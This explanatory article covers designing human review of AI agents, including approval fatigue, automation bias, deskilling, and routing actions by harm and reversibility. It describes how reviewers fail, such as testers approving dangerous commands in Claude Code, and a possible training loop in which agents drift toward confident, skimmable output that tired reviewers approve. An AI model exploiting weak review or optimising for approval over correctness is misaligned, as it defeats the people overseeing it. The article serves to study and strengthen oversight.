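# Designing human review of AI agents so that it catches errors

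## What a review step is for and the four conditions it must meet

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Most agents today run on a large language model, as chatbots do, but they act directly instead of returning text for a person to act on. Companies that deploy agents often keep a person in the process, which is called having a "human in the loop". A review step is the point in the workflow where that person, the reviewer, must judge an agent's action, plan or output. Many review steps are approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

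Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a complaint about a broken lamp, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy and proposes to pay the customer 180 euros. The proposal appears on a clerk's screen. When the clerk presses "approve", the shop pays the refund and the next proposal appears. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, gives refund approval as a typical job for an agent. It lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

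### What the shop might want from the clerk

The shop may want review to prevent harm. A fraudster who has worked out what the agent will believe could take thousands of euros in an afternoon, and a clerk reviewing the refunds might notice. The shop may also want more accurate decisions in ordinary cases, so that customers with valid claims get the right sum and others get nothing. An internal policy or a statute may require human approval, though what the law counts as meaningful review is harder to settle. Finally, managers may want a named person to answer for a refund that goes badly wrong.

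In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles of this kind, including slowing a process down and preserving somebody's job. They point out that the roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives the customer genuine reasons needs insight into the decision but no power over it. For a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough". Crootof and her co-authors suspect that many humans in the loop now play what they call a stand-in role, in which their presence proves that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, regardless of what they contribute.

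Human review can reduce errors and still leave many in place. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse claimants of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of the system's accusations wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure the reviewers' effect. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but it could keep that promise even if 44 per cent of the findings were still wrong.

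The refund step could likewise satisfy the rule and supply the name without reducing harm or improving accuracy, if the clerk approved every proposal unread. Amazon Web Services' guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging each approval with the reviewer's identity and the time, which produces a record that "satisfies compliance requirements". The same page warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. Both can happen in one workflow, so an auditor could confirm that a person approved each refund even though the clerk had read none of the proposals.

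The clerk can also serve as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses that term for people who take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which headlines blamed on human error. The operators shut off pumps that they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. They had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout.

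A review step that records a person's approval but almost never changes the outcome is decorative review. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use a similar term, "fictional human oversight", and observe that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, review can maintain oversight in name only. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use their term to criticise the people who advertise such arrangements. They argue that if a human in a decision process has no evident effect, that human is probably mentioned to make the system look good. They also quote the scholar Ben Green, who charges that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. On that view, a decorative step can be worse than no step, because it lets the agency adopt a system it would otherwise have had to defend.

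If a review step almost never changes the outcome, that should be judged against how often the outcome ought to change. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a week and 20 of them are wrong. A clerk who stops 18 of the 20 and allows everything else has an approval rate (the share of all reviewed actions that the reviewer allows) of 98.2 per cent. A clerk who approves everything without reading it has an approval rate of 100 per cent, which looks much the same on a manager's dashboard. But the first clerk's catch rate (the share of harmful or wrong actions under review that the reviewer stops) is 90 per cent, and the second clerk's is zero.

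### The four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. It argues that a reviewer needs four things to do this reliably, and that the four together are enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system or its effects in ways that matter. How much power this takes depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard its output. Reviewers lack causal power if they can only watch, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which are controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the process ignores by default. A refusal that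 means the clerk must make an awkward call to the customer is unpleasant but still a real option. In an agent workflow, a control may fail because it acts too late, as when the clerk's "stop" takes effect after the bank has settled the transfer. In the extreme case, the agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes as "notification rather than control".

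Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation, though not everything. The reviewer must understand what the agent is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. A summary without evidence does not meet this condition. For example, a clerk who sees only "Lamp arrived broken, policy allows refund, pay 180 euros" cannot tell whether the customer sent a photograph. AWS considers it a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources or possible consequences.

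Programmers, too, sometimes have to approve actions without the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that work on files and lists uninformative approval prompts among the causes in 31 of them. The prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. More detail about the single action will not always help, because the information a reviewer needs may lie elsewhere, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes. Six refunds of 180 euros to six customers look ordinary one at a time, so the clerk needs to see that all six customers share a delivery address.

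Self-control here means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. That takes a clear head and sustained attention, which a reviewer can lose through severe lack of sleep or because the job is monotonous. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A refund queue in which 98 out of 100 proposals are fine is dull in the same way, and telling the clerk to concentrate will not fix that.

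In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often set out to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Agent companies call a related problem approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that users who grow used to confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny. Experiments at approval prompts have also found low catch rates.

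A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to everyone else's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person can have all the necessary power, knowledge and self-control and still make things worse. In ordinary workplaces, the condition fails for less extreme reasons. If the shop pays the clerk a bonus for every hundred proposals cleared, a careful look at a doubtful refund costs the clerk money. Reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through when they doubt that they could justify stopping it. The reviewer is often also the agent's user, who wants the task finished and so has a reason not to keep interrupting it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026)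 centres its argument on this dual role.

Each condition depends on a different design choice. Routing rules determine which actions go ahead, which the system blocks and which go to a reviewer. They mainly support self-control, because they set the length and monotony of the reviewer's queue. The evidence on the reviewer's screen supports epistemic access, the authority to refuse an action, change it or send it to someone else supports causal power, and incentives support fitting intentions.

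### Effectiveness and blame

Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require that a person had a causal connection to the outcome, knew enough about the situation and was in charge of their own conduct. These requirements correspond to the first three conditions. A clerk who meets them is responsible for what happens to the refund, meaning that praise or blame would be fair. The racist admissions officer is responsible in the same sense, so effectiveness must also require fitting intentions.

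Under this formula, a clerk who lacks the power, the knowledge or the self-control to stop a bad refund is not morally responsible for it. A company that installs a reviewer mainly to have somebody to answer for the result would therefore be blaming that clerk unfairly. A clerk who could easily have caught the error but did not bother lacks only fitting intentions and is responsible, though the manager who designed the bonus may share the responsibility. The formula does not settle who is legally liable. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their account as a blueprint for the law, while *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that lawmakers should assign responsibility in ways that avoid scapegoating people for failures often outside their control.

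Reviewers seem to feel less responsible when they can only approve or reject a single action. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system offered each participant all six possible actions or only four, two or one of them, and everyone could also reject all the actions offered. One action plus the right to reject it is almost an approval prompt. Participants in that group felt less responsible for a crash than the others, and they also reported less knowledge and a smaller causal role in it. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and the researchers think this was probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

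The one-action group also made the most accurate decisions, but the simulated AI had left them the correct action in every round until the last, when it failed and every choice led to a crash. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how a reviewer with no real choice sees the job, but it doesn't test whether such a reviewer would catch a mistake.

### Conditions on paper

All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues require only that a reviewer be effective enough for the context, and they don't specify how much is enough. Their definitions use the word "sufficient", and they treat knowledge as sufficient when it lets the reviewer achieve the purpose of the review. That is hard to judge from a description of the workflow. The refund screen may show the photograph and the order history, and the clerk may have a working refuse button and a fixed salary, but wrong refunds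 may still go through.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking human oversight. (Langer and Baum also worked on the four conditions.) With a checklist, an assessor checks whether a stop button exists and whether somebody has told the reviewer about people's tendency to over-trust AI. A checklist is easy to use, but the assessor risks assuming that the oversight works. In an empirical test, reviewers monitor the system for a set period while the assessor records whether they detect the faulty outputs and override them correctly. Such tests need people who know how to run them, the results may not carry over from one setting to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them when the AI system or the staff changes.

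## How reviewers lose attention and skill

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human review that the company commissioned in 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and until August 2026 it asked for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

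The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its auto mode, in which a second AI model allows or blocks an action without asking a person. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5 per cent, so they were a poor second check. Using both would have caught 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, barely more than auto mode alone, and missed 110.

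The testers also caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. If hurried testers got through more prompts, part of the fall may reflect their haste rather than fatigue.

There are other reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer with a real database to lose might read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also read more carefully than usual. Anthropic built the automatic check and published the results in the article that announced the check as the new default. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have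 had a perfect catch rate. So 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate for any particular workplace, though the testers would have had to do several times better for their review to count as reliable.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from earlier in 2026, reports that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's approval prompts in real use. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97 per cent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The rise could mean that users were paying less attention or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, so they do not approve everything they are shown.

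Many users had stopped reviewing some commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestions instead of checking for oneself. The classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, and half of them had the computer's help. The computer was very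 reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better than those who also had the computer.

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two types. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, a report from Skitka's research programme, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where the aid made no error.

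Reviewers can make both errors at an approval prompt. A refund clerk working without an agent has to read the complaint to find out what to pay, whereas a clerk reviewing an agent's proposal starts from "pay 180 euros" and looks for a reason to disagree. If the agent doesn't mention that the customer has already had a refund for the same lamp, the clerk may make an omission error by never checking. The clerk makes a commission error by approving 180 euros when the order history on the screen shows a price of 80 euros.

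The participants were students in a basic simulator, not professional pilots or refund clerks, and the aid monitored instruments instead of proposing actions. But automation bias doesn't depend on tiredness, so it could help explain why testers in the Claude Code study were already missing about 83 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, before hours of clicking could have worn them down.

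### The decline of vigilance

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He built a laboratory version of the job in which people watched a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and had to report the rare times it jumped twice as far. The test lasted more than two hours. Even highly motivated people could not stay attentive that long without making mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. Psychologists call this decline in performance over time the vigilance decrement.

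A catch rate can fall because reviewers become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because they become less ready to report a target. *Beyond detection rate* explains that detection rates alone mix up this ability with this readiness, which is called response bias. A tired clerk may no longer notice that a photograph looks odd. Another clerk may notice it as well as ever but, after an afternoon of refunds that were all fine, want more proof before refusing one. To separate the two explanations, a researcher also has to count how often people refuse harmless actions. Without that count for the Claude Code testers, either explanation could fit the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

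Approving an agent's commands also differs from watching a clock. Mackworth's observers had nothing to do until the pointer jumped, whereas a programmer has to respond to every prompt, often in the middle of other work. Pressing "approve" can become a habit even in someone who is wide awake. The vigilance decrement can explain at most the 12-point drop between the early and late prompts, which is small compared with the share of commands that testers missed from the start.

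### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose four-fold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

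Players of a baggage-screening game were much more likely to miss illegal items that rarely appeared. They had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted these very rare items 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time.

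One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. In some experiments they also seem to get used to responding "nothing here" and do it too quickly. A newer account, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on attention. Its data come from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for one group and in 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the rare-target group. Participants reported their own mind wandering, and the researchers did not control it, so the finding needs support from other kinds of experiment.

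Dangerous actions are rare in most agent workflows. In the shop's refund queue, 2 per cent of the proposals were wrong. The share was lower for a tester who had cleared 50 prompts before the dangerous command. If the company improves the agent, errors become rarer and the reviewer is likely to miss a larger share of them.

A better agent can reduce harm even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a screener sees 1,000 bags, of which 500 contain a weapon, and misses 10 per cent of the weapons. Fifty get through. If only 10 bags contain a weapon and the miss rate rises to 40 per cent, 4 get through. Harm has fallen a great deal, but the screener now stops 6 weapons instead of 450. A company may reasonably ask whether a review step that catches so few errors is worth its cost, though the answer also depends on how bad the remaining errors are.

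### The slower loss of skill

Attention can fail within an hour, but skill may erode over months or years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. A refund clerk who learned to recognise forged receipts by settling claims by hand may lose that skill after three years of approving an agent's proposals, and a newly hired clerk may never have acquired it.

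The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, on the doctor's screen. After the system was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

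The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

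Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), offers other explanations for the drop. He points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase, which they attribute mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme that freed capacity for other patients. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off.

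Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), from Rotterdam and Delft, take a similar view in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise part of a task less once a tool reliably takes it over, and put their effort elsewhere. They think this becomes unsafe only when the institution fails to preserve the skills people need if the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their own work was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

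A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The table therefore contains different measures, so its rates are best compared within each row.

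| Doctors | Before AI | AI switched on | AI switched off, but in use on other days | After AI removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not measured | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, so their results may have reflected a habit that disappears once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial is a weak test of skill loss in experienced doctors, however. The AI made no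 significant difference to their detection rate even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and also found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The medical evidence is therefore stronger for a temporary drop in unaided performance than for a permanent loss of skill.

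All these doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, with or without the marks on the screen. A clerk who only approves an agent's refunds no longer does the underlying job, so people who review agents may lose more skill than these studies suggest, though colonoscopy studies can't settle that.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to agents, concluding that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge that oversight needs, because the user has fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem. A more capable agent also needs less intervention, so the user gets less practice at intervening.

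Their evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy study, an experiment that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The research on programmers is closest to agent review, but it shows that they take shortcuts, not that they have lost the ability to check. Much of the other evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, so it applies better to a programmer who both uses and oversees an agent than to a dedicated reviewer, whose skill would depend on what else the job involves.

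The paper also describes a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users accept their work. A tired user might accept any plan that reads fluently, including one that an alert user would question. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output makes careful review harder, so the next round of approvals is an even worse guide to quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer optimises for approval and approval doesn't reliably indicate correctness.

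Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no experiment in which it has occurred in an agent. Part of it is well supported by research they cite, in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. To look for the rest, they propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They also note that developers are moving towards training on feedback from other AI models, which they take as a reason not to count on human feedback to correct the problem. But this shift would also weaken the loop, because tired users' approvals would have less influence on training.

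Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents, in which case companies would be redesigning their workflows for a temporary problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan of many steps is under way. They point to the growing number of people who report trouble keeping their attention on agents. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, and that some improvements make oversight harder. For example, they cite a finding that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

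The first reply is the strongest, because reading a result will still differ from authorising an action however familiar agents become. Self-reports are weaker evidence, since people can find a job tedious and still do it well. The Norwegian trial partly supports the objectors, at least on lasting loss of skill. Claude Code's users have also adapted, but many did so by writing rules that let them skip the prompts, which saves their attention without making them better reviewers.

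### Remedies that act on the reviewer

Breaks have been tested the longest. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes an early experiment in which people responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, but faster after an interruption at 40 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, citing later laboratory work on rest and vigilance. They also recommend dividing long or high-stakes oversight into shifts, modelled on the legal limits on airline crews' duty hours. These recommendations apply results from monitoring tasks to the oversight of agents, without a test at approval prompts. The Claude Code study suggests that breaks could do only a limited amount there. Even if a break made a tired tester as good as a fresh one, the tester would catch only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, up from about 5 per cent.

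Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, to counter both fatigue and loss of skill. The Polish centres were in effect rotating their doctors, because the AI was off on some days and 47 per cent of the examinations in the second period were done without it. Unaided detection still fell. It might have fallen further if the doctors had used AI every day, but the study had no such group, so we can't tell whether rotation protected them.

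A related proposal is for reviewers to work regularly without AI. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation, and to measure performance with and without AI separately. Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee agents to keep doing the underlying task themselves. For the shop, that might mean that each clerk settles some claims from scratch every week without seeing the agent's proposal. The Norwegian results are consistent with this idea, since the doctors returned to near their earlier detection rates after a period without AI. But that trial did not compare doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who had none, so the proposal, though sensible, has not been tested directly.

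The evidence for different forms of training is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues suggest teaching people which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output and how to notice when their own attention is slipping. They do not report a trial of such courses with people who review agents. A course might help reviewers who don't know what a dangerous command looks like, but it is less likely to help those who know and have stopped reading.

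Researchers have tested practice on known examples more directly, in visual search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got immediate feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

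Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattering the known examples through the task worked about as well as a single burst. Their first experiment had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10 per cent of 250 real displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target and immediate feedback improved detection in the real ones, without a significant rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the examples helped by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. Placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a reviewer's queue uses the same principle.

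The benefit depended on how closely the examples matched the real targets. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often among the examples. Practice on forged receipts might therefore do little to help a clerk notice six refunds going to the same address.

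## Choosing which actions reach a person

Breaks, practice and seeded errors are meant to improve a reviewer's performance on the same queue. A company can also shorten the queue and choose more carefully which cases enter it. Reviewer capacity is the number of cases a person can judge in a period before accuracy falls. If a refund clerk can judge 40 proposals carefully in a morning, every harmless proposal in the queue uses up one of the 40. The routing rules determine which cases use that capacity.

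When every action gets the same depth of review, the work grows with the number of actions until reviewers skim, queues stall or the team weakens the rule, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). It cites a 2025 experiment in which sending people selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15 per cent compared with sending them every case, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

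### When sending more catches less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how sending more actions to a reviewer could be more dangerous, though most people would expect it to be safer. For example, a company whose rules send a reviewer five hundred actions a day could be at greater risk than one whose rules send five.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. An automatic guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead and the rest go to the reviewer. Each combination has a cost:

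| Turan's label | Action goes ahead | Action goes to the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If an action has a 3 per cent chance of being one that should be blocked and is otherwise safe, letting it go ahead carries an average penalty of 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, while sending it to the reviewer carries a penalty of 1. With these numbers, sending an action to the reviewer gives the lower average penalty whenever that chance exceeds 2 per cent. Few guards can put the chance below 2 per cent in a hard case, and the threshold with the lowest penalty for Turan's guard sent the reviewer almost everything.

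But the table takes for granted that a dangerous action does no harm once it reaches a person. Turan therefore adds a reviewer who tires. After n cases, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to n = 25 and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case. Reliability is 0.5 at n = 50 and reaches its floor of 0.2 at n = 65.

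Under this formula, average reliability is about 65 per cent over a queue of 80 cases and about 49 per cent over all 125. The reviewer has only a 0.2 chance of correctly refusing a dangerous action in the last 45 cases, so any dangerous action there will probably get through. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions to send for review so that the fewest dangerous ones got through, counting both "needs approval" and "should be blocked" as dangerous.

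| Reviewer capacity (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent 64 per cent of all actions, compared with about 47 when the reviewer saw everything. The 35 include actions that the guard allowed without sending them to the reviewer.

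The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result follows from that assumption, because if reliability falls steeply enough, there is always a point beyond which sending the reviewer more cases does harm. The 125 actions are also far more dangerous than those in a normal queue. The results count every dangerous action equally, although some are ten times worse than others in the cost table, so a company using the method would do better to minimise total cost.

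The Claude Code testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even when fresh, so for reviewers like them a shorter queue would save time but prevent few misses. The simulation is more relevant to people who review well when fresh, such as a clerk who knows the refund policy well and has the evidence on the screen.

### Sorting actions into four routes

To write routing rules, a company first has to list what the agent can do. A list of tools is too coarse, because one tool can do both harmless and destructive things. The same command may move a file to the trash or delete it permanently, depending on a single setting. The company also needs a default for actions missing from the list. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats every unrecognised action as irreversible until somebody classifies it.

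The next step is to score each action for harm, reversibility and uncertainty. Harm covers how bad a mistake would be and how many people it would affect. For reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a default policy:

| Class | What recovery requires | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
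| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

In the shop, looking up an order is R0. A refund to the wrong customer is probably R3, because the shop has to ask for the money back. An email to a customer is R4, because the customer can still remember it after the shop deletes its copy.

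Reversibility and harm need separate scores. Sending an email with a spelling mistake is irreversible but trivial, while an action that the company can fully compensate for may still hurt somebody in the meantime. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that sends an action to a person if the agent's chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or its cost exceeds a limit. An agent that emails 300 order confirmations a day would fill the clerk's queue under that rule. Waghmare and Sufi gave 115 of 536 real agent tools the R4 label in their draft register, so a company that asks for review of every irreversible action could exhaust its reviewers on minor ones.

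Claims that an action can be undone need testing. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed an agent's edit by restoring the whole file, they also erased a colleague's later edits in every test that included them. Removing only the agent's change preserved the colleague's work if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

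Uncertainty is how likely the agent is to be wrong in a given case. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 16 agent systems and 750 cases, found that an agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. The agents answered questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated their confidence. One agent got 72.8 per cent right by itself and another got 72.5 per cent. To meet a target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first agent's cases but only 29.6 per cent of the second's, presumably because the second agent's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

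Chatrath and colleagues choose a review threshold by replaying saved runs under many candidates, picking the cheapest one that meets the target, and testing it on cases they have not used. Replay works when review comes at the end of a task. If a reviewer can step in halfway, their decision changes what the agent does next, so the company has to rerun or simulate the whole process.

With the three scores in hand, the company can assign each action to one of four routes:

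- **Allow** suits actions that change nothing or could do only trivial harm.
- **Allow with undo** suits actions that somebody can reverse by a tested method before the harm spreads.
- **Block** suits actions that could do severe harm and that the agent has no good reason to take. Asking about them uses up attention and gives a tired reviewer the chance to approve one.
- **Ask a person** suits the remainder, where a mistake would matter and the reviewer may know something that the rules leave out.

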